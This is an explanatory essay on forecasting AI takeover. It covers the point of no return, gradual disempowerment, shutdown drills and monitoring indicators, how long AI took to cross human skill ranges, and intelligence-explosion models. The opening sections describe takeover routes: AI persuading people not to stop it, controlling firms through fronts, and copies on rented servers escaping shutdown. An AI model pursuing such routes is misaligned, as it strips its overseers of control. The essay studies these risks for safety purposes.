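Kokotajlo thinks that the date to forecast is earlier than any victory. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, a post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he defines the point of no return as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He gives three examples of how it could come before AI has visibly taken control:

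- A superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon build and release their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger.
- Many weak, specialised AI systems are making so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing progress or keeping AI out of positions of power.
- AI is good at little except persuasion, but persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that no government or company will take the risk seriously.

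In the last example, AI systems may control few resources, and they would lose any war. People have still lost control of the future because they can no longer reason together, and the AI that eventually takes over may not exist yet. So the point of no return can come before AI systems have any of the three kinds of power.

Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten in 2026, defines the point of no return more narrowly, as the moment when people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. Either the AI could do so immediately, or it controls so much of the government and economy that people can't coordinate to stop it from eventually becoming able to. A footnote adds that the AI must be able to survive without people, so it needs a plan for producing electricity and running data centres.

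The two definitions can give different dates for the same events. In Kokotajlo's example of the confined AI, people could still delete the system they have, and may be able to stop the next one if they act in time. If it is clear that they won't stop it, they have passed Kokotajlo's point of no return, but perhaps not Alexander's. Under Alexander's definition, people who would be helpless against an AI have passed the point of no return even if the AI is benevolent and never harms them.

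Alexander guesses that AI systems will hold more power than humanity only when there is either widespread superhuman AI or a much stronger but less widespread superintelligence. His median estimate for this is ten years after AGI. It could happen sooner if AI becomes superhuman at persuasion, because AI could then talk people out of stopping it.

People could not observe either date directly, because both depend on what people could have done, and the only sure way to find that out is to try. A government that tries to regain control and fails learns that it is too late, but not whether it was already too late five years earlier.

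### When there is no single moment

Kokotajlo allows that people might lose their influence gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops that possibility in full, arguing that people could permanently lose control even if AI never makes a sudden leap and no AI system seeks power.

The argument is that economies and states serve people because they depend on them. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Firms have to please people because people have money, and people have money mainly because firms need their work. States likewise need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. States that live off oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be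 less answerable to them. If AI did the work, generated the tax revenue and did the policing, every state could become less answerable to its citizens in the same way.

Competition would push firms and countries to reduce human oversight of AI, because those that insisted on careful oversight would lose to those that didn't. Remedies could also move the problem elsewhere. If governments taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would have money again, but they would depend on a state that no longer relied on them.

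Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever while their share of decisions shrinks towards zero, and their prosperity hides the change. In the absolute form, they struggle to afford food or land because AI systems can pay more for the same resources. Neither form requires an AI to disobey its owner, since each system could follow its instructions while owners as a group lose the ability to stop delegating. Comparing the resources of loyal and disloyal systems would therefore not reveal either form.

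*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a process with no single agent behind it and no single defining event, which makes the shift in power very hard to date. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts the loss as permanent when people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of getting it back. A country that lets AI run its courts for ten years and then returns them to human judges would meet only the first condition.

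### Why people might keep power for a long time

AI could surpass people in skill long before it surpasses them in power. People mine the copper, build the chip factories and repair the power lines, and until robots can do all of this, an AI that got rid of people would lose its electricity supply. War also needs soldiers and equipment, which is partly why Christiano thought AI looked better suited to producing things than to fighting.

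People may also adopt AI most slowly where power is greatest. Alexander expects them to be very slow to give AI control of dangerous systems. They will probably let it run small parts first and wait until it stops making mistakes before giving it more. An army could use AI to plan deliveries for years before letting it choose a target.

Human institutions can also push back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual catastrophe describe how each loss of influence makes the next more likely, but leave out how people might notice, organise and resist. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He still expects that fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict, perhaps before the AI arrives.

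Kulveit and colleagues anticipate some of this. They expect restrictions on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a rule the more value it sacrifices, and a country that restricts AI alone may end up weaker than those that don't. Whether they or Jedlička is right depends largely on whether countries can agree to restrict it together.

The physical argument is a strong reason to doubt that AI could win suddenly, since nobody can build enough robots for the whole world overnight. It is weaker evidence that people could reverse AI's decisions. A city whose hospitals and food deliveries run on AI depends on it as much as the AI depends on the city's electricians, and the electricians would have to agree to strike before they could use that dependence against it.

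### What could people track?

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring several indicators, including AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, the amount it spends without supervision, and its role in courts and security forces. They give no values for these indicators.

The share of work that AI does without human review would show how much people have delegated, but not whether they review the rest properly. A clerk who approves 600 of an AI's loan decisions in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, yet all 600 count as reviewed. A high share also wouldn't prove that people have lost power. Spam filters discard vast numbers of emails that nobody checks, but anyone can turn the filters off.

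The closest thing to a measurement comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of individuals' real conversations with AI assistants. It found cases in which assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions that depended on the users' own values, and users appeared to follow them word for word. It also found users treating the AI as an authority. In data from user feedback, the potential for disempowerment rose over time, for reasons that remain uncertain. A person who lets an AI write a break-up message can stop doing so at any time, but the study doesn't measure whether a society could stop relying on AI.

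Governments could hold drills to test whether people can shut AI systems down. A bank might run without AI for one weekend a year while inspectors record what breaks. This would reveal lost skills and missing backups. But a bank can manage a weekend more easily than a year, and switching off one bank's systems is much easier than switching off every bank's at once. A drill also covers only known systems, so it would miss copies on servers that somebody had rented for an AI. And it can't show whether a government would order a shutdown that would cause a recession.

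Finally, researchers could track how far AI depends on human labour for chips and electricity. As long as no data centre could keep running without people, an AI that eliminated humanity would not survive for long. This measure is therefore the best of the three for ruling out the immediate form of Alexander's point of no return. It can't rule out the other form, in which AI still needs people but controls so much of the government and economy that people can't coordinate to stop it from becoming independent of them. For example, technicians at a chip plant would count as evidence that AI still needs people, even if an AI had chosen the plant's products, hired its managers and paid for the building through a company the technicians believed was run by humans.

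## How long has AI taken to pass through the human range in single skills?

Records of when AI overtook people in single skills, such as chess, are the nearest thing to observed data on how long a takeoff might last. Nobody has yet seen AI go from human level to superintelligence, or come to hold more power than humanity.

AI Impacts, a research group co-founded by Katja Grace, gathered much of the data in 2020. For each skill, its researchers defined a beginner level and a best-human level, then looked for the first machine to reach each one. They counted the years between the two as the time AI took to cross the human range.

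### From beginner to champion

Chess has the clearest records because players have Elo ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose. The difference between two ratings predicts how games between the players will go. If one player's rating is d points higher, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player with a lead of 200 points should therefore score about 76 points in every 100 games.

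AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner's Elo rating at 800 and the best human's at 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. The first complete chess program, from 1957, may have played at about 800, though that figure comes from an unsourced diagram. The program Rybka reached 2902 in 2006, so the crossing took about 49 years. AI Impacts uses 2006 as the end date, though many people would use 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It rejected the earlier date because a player can win a match without being stronger overall.

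On these figures, chess programs gained about 43 points a year on their way through the human range. From 2006 to 2020 the top rating rose from 2902 to 3558, or about 47 points a year. So programs left the champions behind at roughly the speed at which they had passed everyone else. By 2020 the best one had a rating 676 points above Carlsen's peak, and by the formula it would have scored 98 out of 100 against him. (This is only rough, because machines and people earn their ratings on separate lists.)

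AI took more than 30 years to pass through the human range in Go. Programs were better than human beginners by 1987, and in May 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) supports the end date by citing a newer version that won 89 of 100 games against the May version. The newer version should therefore have been about Ke Jie's equal even if the May version would normally have won only 11 percent of its games against him.

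Draughts took 33 to 38 years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). The start date is uncertain because nobody recorded how well Arthur Samuel's early programs played. The end date is a little early, because the program Chinook never beat the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in a match. They drew six games in 1994 before Tinsley withdrew because of cancer.

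People could probably have written a program that beat beginners at the video game StarCraft as soon as it came out in 1998. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) ends the interval in December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against a professional who had come about 13th in that year's championship circuit. AI therefore took about 20 years to reach a high professional level, though the result depends partly on how fast the program is allowed to give commands. By October 2019 AlphaStar could defeat 99.8 percent of human players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019), so it still hadn't clearly passed the best players.

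AI passed through the human range much more quickly in image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures, and the person or program being tested gets five guesses at what each one shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that AI reached the level of untrained humans in 2012 and that of trained humans three years later, in 2015.

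| Skill | Reached beginner level | Reached the top of the range | Who marks the top | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | highest-rated human ever | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | top-ranked player | more than 30 |
| Draughts | 1956 to 1961 | 1994 | world champion | 33 to 38 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | strong professional | about 20 |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | trained annotator | 3 |

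### Where the range is cut

The ImageNet figure depends heavily on how little people have practised the task. The beginner level, 81 percent, is the median score of five people the researchers asked to try it. The top level comes from the better of two annotators, who got 5.1 percent wrong after studying the categories and practising on a few hundred images. Chess champions, by contrast, are the best of millions of players and have trained since childhood. If ImageNet had such professionals, the top of the human range might be higher and AI might have needed longer to reach it.

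Starting the measurement higher in the human range can shorten the time from decades to months. Scott Alexander pointed out in his Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) that as late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional Go player in a fair game. Six months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. Fourteen months after that, it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. AI therefore took more than 30 years to go from beginner to champion in Go, but less than two years to go from its first win over a professional to its win over Ke Jie.

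AI doesn't always pass through the top of the range quickly. A chess program improving by 43 rating points a year would need about 16 years to get from the start of professional level, about 2200, to Carlsen's peak. Diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs is an even clearer example. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, found that the first program, in 1996, was already just below expert level. It caught 88 percent of cases and correctly cleared 84 percent of healthy eyes, while specialists caught 82 percent and cleared 95 percent. Google's program reached expert level in late 2016, 20 years after the first program, although Johnson gives the time as about ten years.

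The upper part of the human range matters more for takeoffs than the lower part, because human-level AI, on most definitions, starts near the professional level. The 49 years for chess include decades in which programs played like amateurs, and a takeoff would skip those decades. But a takeoff also continues well past the best human, which the beginner-to-champion figures don't cover.

### Puzzles and the Mathematical Olympiad

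In ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. The average test-taker solved 60 percent. The best model in the ARC Prize Foundation's May 2025 paper solved 3.0 percent. In February 2026, Google announced that Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6 percent, a result the foundation had verified. AI went from near zero to well above the average test-taker in about nine months.

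How that compares with people in general is less certain. The test-takers were not a representative sample, according to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. The designers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, typically out of nine or ten who tried. A team of people could therefore in principle solve every puzzle, and 84.6 percent falls short of that. The gap between an average person and a team can be large. On the test's easier predecessor, online workers averaged 64 percent on one set of puzzles, but 99 percent of those puzzles were solved by at least one of the ten workers who tried them.

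The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. AI took two years to go from a silver medal to full marks:

- In July 2024 Google's systems reached silver-medal standard by solving four problems, but took two to three days over them.
- In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, as Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports. That was exactly enough for gold. Five human contestants got full marks.
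- In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote) said that their models had scored 42. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026).

Xiaohongshu says that the contest's organisers graded its model's answers. An investor also reported full marks for four other models, but Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that AI agents, not the organisers, graded those answers. The contestants are all under 20, so even a perfect score doesn't show that AI matches the best adult mathematicians. And because the maximum score is 42, the contest can't measure progress beyond it.

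Scores like these aren't comparable with game ratings. A rating has no upper limit, and a gain of 100 points means the same improvement in expected results at any level. A gain in percentage score depends on how much the test's questions vary in difficulty. A model that gets slightly better may go from solving almost none of the puzzles to almost all of them if they are about equally hard, but gain only a few points if their difficulty varies widely. Designers also tend to publish tests that current AI fails, which makes a low first score likely. The jump from 3.0 to 84.6 percent is therefore weaker evidence of a sudden gain in ability than it looks.

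It's also unclear whether AI is crossing the human range faster than it used to. AI took two years to go from silver to full marks at the Olympiad, but in Go it took less than two years to go from first beating a professional to beating the top-ranked player in 2017.

### The village idiot and Einstein

Some writers expect AI to cross the human range quickly because they think the range is narrow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued this in a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*. He put the village idiot and Einstein almost together on a scale of intelligence, though in everyday life they seem to mark its two ends. A mouse and a chimp were a little to their left, and a large empty space was to their right. He argued that the idiot and Einstein have brains with the same parts, and that a chimp couldn't tell them apart. Bostrom used the same comparison in *Superintelligence*.

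If AI moves along that line at a steady pace, it could take decades to get from mouse to chimp to idiot and then pass Einstein almost at once. In Alexander's version, AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020, a chimp in 2030, an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

Grace rejects the inference in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), which compares human brains to a yard full of rocket cars that all have the same design, though some barely move because a part is broken. A mechanic might fix one of those in an afternoon. Someone who is building a car from scratch, and has just got it to walking pace, may still be two centuries of engineering away from a rocket car. Similarly, a person of low intelligence may have a brain that contains nearly all the design work of Einstein's, with a few faults. An AI at that person's level would not have that design, so it could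 not reach Einstein's level through a few repairs.

Harmful mutations could cause those faults. New mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in intelligence even if a better brain were very hard to design. Grace adds that dead brains also closely resemble living ones, yet AI passed the level of a dead person long ago without being about to pass living people.

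This shows that similar brains are poor evidence for a quick crossing. Her evidence for a slow one, given in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), is about four decades of progress in chess and two in backgammon. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* adds that people differ enormously in what they achieve. In a 1957 study, the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that in many tasks the typical practitioner is much closer to a beginner than to the best.

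Alexander came to find Grace's examples convincing, but one possible explanation for them worried him. The human range may really be wide, with Einstein as far above the average person as that person is above a mouse. AI improving at a steady pace would then take a long time to cross it. But evolution produced human brains from ape-like ones in a short time by its standards, so intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists, and a wide human range doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff. He compares this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen.

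### How far do single skills stand for general ability?

Grace argues that if AI crosses the human range slowly in each narrow skill, it should also cross it slowly in general ability. For example, a job might need ten skills, with AI entering the human range in them at different times over a decade and taking 15 years to cross each range. AI would then take 25 years to go from beginner level in the first skill to the top level in all ten.

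The argument is strongest if developers build a separate program for each skill, as they did for chess and Go, but they now improve many skills with one system. Google reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think also reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems and a rating of 3455 on Codeforces, a programming contest site. Skills that improve together could enter the human range at about the same time, and the ten-skill job would then take closer to 15 years than 25.

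The sample of skills is also skewed. One commenter on Alexander's post observed that people hold contests between humans and machines only where both have a chance. A list of famous contests therefore leaves out skills such as arithmetic, where computers passed people very quickly, and handling objects, where robots were still clumsy when AI Impacts looked. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that for some skills, researchers have tested machines only against experts, so nobody can say when AI passed beginners.

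Money and hardware may matter even more. Christopher Strachey wrote the first draughts program in his spare time, whereas Google's DeepMind had far more to spend on Go. If investment rises sharply just as AI starts to do valuable work, AI could pass through the upper human range faster than games suggest. Chess programs also gained little from extra hardware, only 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling by Grace's estimate. From the weak link between brain size and intelligence, she guesses that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 points. At that rate, AI could cover the 2,082 points from beginner to Carlsen's peak in about seven doublings, compared with 35 to 69 from hardware alone at the chess programs' rate. The 300 is a very rough guess, but even 150 would make the crossing at least twice as fast.

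The human-written text that language models learn from may bring them quickly to the level of good professionals and then help much less, because it has many examples of expert work and none of superhuman work. The October 2017 version of AlphaGo avoided this limit by learning entirely from games against itself, which works because the rules of Go decide who has won. Developers can do something similar in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof. It would be much harder in diplomacy, where a strategy may take years to succeed or fail.

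A chess program that gains 100 rating points is no better at writing chess programs, so progress in computer chess never sped itself up. AI Impacts accepts that past crossings are less informative if AI improves itself, as Good expected, because AI could then pass through the human range much faster than it did in any of these games.

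## How do models calculate the interval from AI doing AI research?

An AI that gets better at AI research helps build its successor, and most attempts to calculate the length of a takeoff start from this fact. Forecasters estimate how much research separates one level of AI from the next, and then how much faster that research will go as AI does more of it.

### The feedback loop

Suppose an AI company has a new model that can write and debug its researchers' code.

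1. The researchers get through their experiments sooner, so they find better ways of training AI sooner.
2. With the better methods, the company trains a more capable model on the chips it already has.
3. The new model takes over more of the research, such as deciding which experiments are worth running.
4. The next improvement takes less time, and the company goes round the loop again.

But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each one takes more work than the one before. The loop speeds up only if AI adds research effort faster than improvements get harder to find.

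A simple equation shows how the two compare. It assumes that AI does all the research and that the company buys no more chips. A is the level of the software, meaning how much work the company gets out of each chip:

Growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

The constant c sets the initial pace, λ (lambda) is the return to research effort, and β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Suppose software efficiency doubles, so the same chips do twice as much research. If λ is 0.75, the extra effort alone would make progress 2^0.75, or about 1.68, times as fast. The gain is less than double because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts. If β is 0.5, ideas have also become 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as hard to find. Progress is then 1.68 ÷ 1.41, or about 1.19, times as fast as before, so the next doubling takes 84 percent as long as the last one.

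In general, each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. Here are the first five doublings, in months, for two values of λ:

| Doubling | λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Third | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| Fourth | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| Fifth | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| All five | about 22 | about 35 |

After five doublings, the software is 32 times as good in both columns, and the times differ by only about a year. The gap grows with more doublings, and ten take about 31 months with the higher λ and 84 months with the lower one. With the higher λ, the equation gives infinitely many doublings in just over three years. That is impossible, so the equation must fail at some point, presumably when there is little left to gain from each chip.

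The most important factor is whether λ is bigger than β, because progress speeds up if it is. Researchers often express this as the ratio λ ÷ β, which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the total research ever done on it. Progress therefore speeds up when the ratio is above one. Tom Davidson estimated the ratio at about 1.25 from past data, in the Open Philanthropy report that measures takeoff by the share of tasks AI could automate. He called one of the inputs shaky, and 1.25 is close enough to one that correcting a modest error could put the ratio below one, which would mean progress slows down.

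Davidson returned to the subject in 2025 with Houlden, in work for the research organisation Forethought. They asked how fast and how large a "software intelligence explosion" would be, in which AI improves itself faster and faster without more chips. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), they judged whether one would happen mainly from trends in how efficiently AI reaches a given level of performance. These trends are real data, which is rare in this field, but they come from years when companies were also buying far more chips for experiments. If the extra chips caused much of the improvement, a company that added AI researchers but no chips would improve more slowly than the trend suggests.

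### Distance divided by speed

Davidson's 2023 model covers the approach to human-level AI, from AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. It calculates how long this takes by dividing the gap in capability by the speed of progress.

The distance is the increase in "effective compute" needed to train the better AI. Effective compute is the number of computing operations used in training, multiplied by the quality of the software. For example, one operation with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. Davidson's best guess is that training AI that can do every task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do a fifth of them. He considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

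Davidson based this guess on several rough clues. The language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would take 90,000 times as much training. He got a smaller estimate from human brains. A 10 percent bigger brain is associated with about five more IQ points, so a brain ten times bigger might add 120 points, enough to cross the gap, if the pattern holds that far. A model ten times bigger might take 100 times as much training. Davidson calls this extrapolation heroic.

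To estimate the speed, he calculates effective compute by multiplying the money spent on the largest training run, the computing power that a dollar buys and the quality of the software. He assumes that investors "wake up" once AI could automate about 6 percent of tasks. From then on, the share of the world's AI chips in the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a limit, while total spending on chips doubles every three years. If people do all the research, effective compute grows about tenfold every two years, so a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years.

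That calculation leaves out the feedback loop. When Davidson adds it, AI does a growing share of the research on software and chips, so both improve faster. AI also does more of the work in the rest of the economy, and some of the extra output pays for more chips. In his full simulation, bottlenecks that the simpler calculation ignores lengthen the interval to about 12 years without automation. With automation, it is about 5 years.

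He then ran the simulation many times with different inputs, and the median fell to about three years, partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work. By the time AI could do 20 percent of tasks in the economy, it might already be doing 40 percent of the tasks in AI research.

The model's results, in years, are less spread out than Davidson's own beliefs:

| Chance that the takeoff is shorter | Model | Davidson's own guess |
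|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 |

He widened the range because the model leaves out both some kinds of sudden progress, which would shorten the takeoff, and delays in training and deploying AI, which would lengthen it.

Davidson guesses that going from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year, though he says this was not his main focus. His guess depends mainly on software. He expects AGI to make software research more than ten times as productive, at a time when software is already doubling about once a year. That would fit ten doublings into a year and make the software about 1,000 times as good. But his simulation assumes that software for training AGI doubles only every two and a half years. At that rate, a tenfold speed-up would give four doublings in a year and make the software 16 times as good.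 Neither figure accounts for any change in how hard ideas are to find. Nobody knows how many doublings separate AGI from superintelligence, so we can't tell whether either figure would be enough.

### Tasks that resist automation

Research could also slow down because AI can't do all of it. Suppose AI does half the tasks in a research project instantly and for nothing. The human researchers can then spend all their time on the other half, and the project goes twice as fast. If AI does a share f of the tasks, the speed-up is:

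1 ÷ (1 − f)

So AI that did 90 percent of the tasks would speed up research tenfold, and doing those tasks better would not increase the speedup further. The remaining 10 percent might include judging which results to believe or persuading managers to allocate chips.

Davidson thinks the limit is looser than this. If AI does its half of the work in enormous quantities, that partly makes up for the shortage of human work. For example, a team with unlimited free programming could build ten versions of an experiment and spend less time deciding between them. He estimates that automating half the tasks would speed up the work by a factor of 2 to 8, and automating three quarters by a factor of 4 to about 60. He describes the evidence behind these ranges as only weakly relevant.

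Thomas Kwa tested the stricter formula in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In his model, AI never automates all of AI research, and a surplus of AI work on one task never makes up for a shortage of human work on another. The median date for automating 99 percent of AI research is still 2032. In most of his simulations, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035.

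In this model, the human share of the work doesn't hold research back for long because it keeps shrinking. Once AI does more than half the research, each further gain in capability automates a roughly constant fraction of what remains. Going from 90 percent to 99 percent automation raises the maximum research speedup from tenfold to a hundredfold.

Kwa's reply therefore works only if AI can eventually do nearly all the tasks. If the law required a person to approve every large training run, for instance, and approvals took up a tenth of all research effort, automation would stop at 90 percent and could speed up research at most tenfold, however capable AI became. Kwa says that most of his inputs are educated guesses and that he spent about 15 hours on the project. He also regards the result as a timeline, not a takeoff forecast, because his model doesn't include superhuman skill at choosing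 experiments, which could make progress even faster.

### Human years divided by a multiplier

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates the interval more directly. It divides the takeoff into three steps and estimates how long each would take if people did all the research with no additional chips. It then estimates how much AI would speed up the research.

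The steps run between four kinds of AI:

- A superhuman coder does the job of the best human programmer in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. People still decide what to try.
- A superhuman AI researcher does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, again faster and in many copies.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is much better still. On a scale that counts doublings of skill, its lead over the company's best person is twice the best person's lead over the company's median researcher.
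- An artificial superintelligence has a lead of that size over the best professionals in every cognitive task.

These are their median estimates:

| Step | Time with people only | Research speed-up, from start to end of step | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | about 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | about 4 months |
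| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | about 2 months |

(The 4 years leave out a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, so that the step takes no time.)

The middle step would take about nine months at a speed-up of 25 (19 years divided by 25) and about one month at a speed-up of 250. The speed-up rises from 25 to 250 during the step, so the step's length is between the two. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate it with a simulation that raises the speed-up gradually. They assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as it does in their scenario. Their median date for superintelligence is then April 2028, 13 months later, and about a century of human research would be done in that time.

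The figure of 19 years depends on a chain of guesses. They assume that it takes ten years of research to build an AI equal to the company's median researcher, and five more to match the best one. Total research therefore grows from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. Since they define the next step as twice as big, they apply that factor twice:

15 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 34 years in total, or about 19 more

If the climb from median to best took ten years instead of five, the factor would be 2, and the same calculation would give 60 more years, more than triple the earlier answer. This sensitivity to a guess is partly why their range for the step, with people only, runs from 2.3 to 380 years. For the final step, the range is 2.4 to a million years.

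Their estimates of the speed-up also involve a lot of judgement. When they listed all the ways in which superhuman researchers would help and multiplied the effects, they got 417. They rejected this because it felt too high. Two survey-based methods gave 26 and 24, so they settled on 25. One of those surveys had five respondents, all current or former employees of leading AI companies, whose answers to a similar question ranged from 1.5 to 20.

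Small groups of outside forecasters at FutureSearch expected the first two steps to take longer, with medians of about seven months and a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 percent range for the date of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. In December 2025 they added a note saying the forecast relies substantially on intuition, because there isn't enough evidence to settle the matter by extrapolation.

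### Waiting for chips

The most serious objection to a takeoff driven by software alone is that experiments need chips. AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments. A company can run a million copies of a brilliant programmer, but if they all need to train test models on the same chips, most of them will be waiting too.

Kokotajlo and Lifland accept much of it. They think that superhuman coders would write code about 100 times faster but speed up research as a whole only about 5 times. The fivefold gain would come from using the chips better. Coders could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, or design a smaller version that answers the same question. A company could also give all its chips to its best project, because the next experiment would be ready by the time the last one finished.

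One estimate of the effect of faster researchers is based on informal polls that asked how much research would suffer with a tenth of the computing power. It puts progress at a leading company at about 40 percent of its normal pace with a tenth of the computing power, and about 22 percent with a thirtieth. Researchers who think 30 times as fast have only a thirtieth as many chips for each hour of thought, so their progress would be about 7 times as fast as before (30 × 0.22). The polls were small and unscientific, and researchers who have always had plenty of chips may be poor judges of how they would manage with fewer.

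The inputs to Kwa's model show how serious the objection could be. He attributes most research progress to computing power and gives labour an exponent, λ, of at most 0.35. He puts β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, between 0.3 and 1. If we set λ to 0.2 and β to 0.65, near the middle of his ranges, in the equation from the start of this section, each doubling of software takes about 37 percent longer than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the first five take about five years in total.

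In METR's model, AI still improves very fast because the supply of chips keeps growing, with computing power rising 2.6-fold every year until 2029 and more slowly after that. So a takeoff could be fast even if software progress alone didn't drive it. But its speed would depend on factories and power stations, which people can see and governments can regulate.

The main reply is that AI could choose better experiments, a skill researchers call research taste. Suppose one in twenty of a laboratory's experiments leads to an improvement. An AI that picked well enough to raise this to one in four would make progress five times as fast with the same chips.

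Kokotajlo and Lifland have a little evidence that taste varies widely among people. They asked eight friends, all current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to compare a company in which everyone was as good as its best employee with one in which everyone was as good as its median employee. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast at the first company, with a factor of 3.25 coming from better choice of experiments. They then guess that AI at the limits of intelligence could gain at least another factor of 1,000 from taste alone, because the benefits of better taste don't seem to level off among the best people. The final steps of their takeoff depend on this guess, which extrapolates a long way from eight people's opinions.

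### The revised model

In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others replaced the *AI 2027* calculation with a single model that covers both timelines and takeoff. It has three stages. In the first, AI takes over all of an AI company's coding. In the second, its research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher and people are no longer needed for the research. In the third, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

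Unlike the earlier forecast, the new model lets the company's supply of chips grow. It also doesn't assume that the feedback loop will keep going. In some simulations, AI goes from matching the best researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, progress tapers off and the company needs more chips to reach superintelligence.

The fastest takeoffs usually involve what the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity, in which each doubling of AI capabilities takes less time than the last even if neither chips nor coding improves. This happens if AI's research taste improves faster than good experiments get harder to find. It is the same comparison as the one between λ and β, with taste in place of the number of researchers. Better coding helps less at each stage because the supply of chips still limits experiments.

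With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26 percent chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of automated coding, and a 43 percent chance that it arrives within three years. His own estimates are 30 and 60 percent. He raised the three-year figure mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which could restart a takeoff that had stalled for lack of chips. He adds that AI companies with vast amounts of labour could switch to kinds of research that need fewer experiments.

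Lifland's median estimate for the takeoff is now between one and three years, compared with about one year in *AI 2027*. In the new model, full automation of coding arrives three to five years later than in the old one. Most of that delay came from rethinking how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, not from new data.

Kokotajlo considers it the best existing model of an intelligence explosion, but trusts it less on takeoff than on timelines. Kwa found that one of its 33 inputs, which sets whether AI's progress on longer tasks speeds up by itself, can move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. His own model has only eight inputs and reaches similar conclusions about timelines, which suggests that those conclusions don't depend on the finer details. But his model leaves out research taste, so it can't be used to check the takeoff in the same way.

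### Tests that take a fixed time

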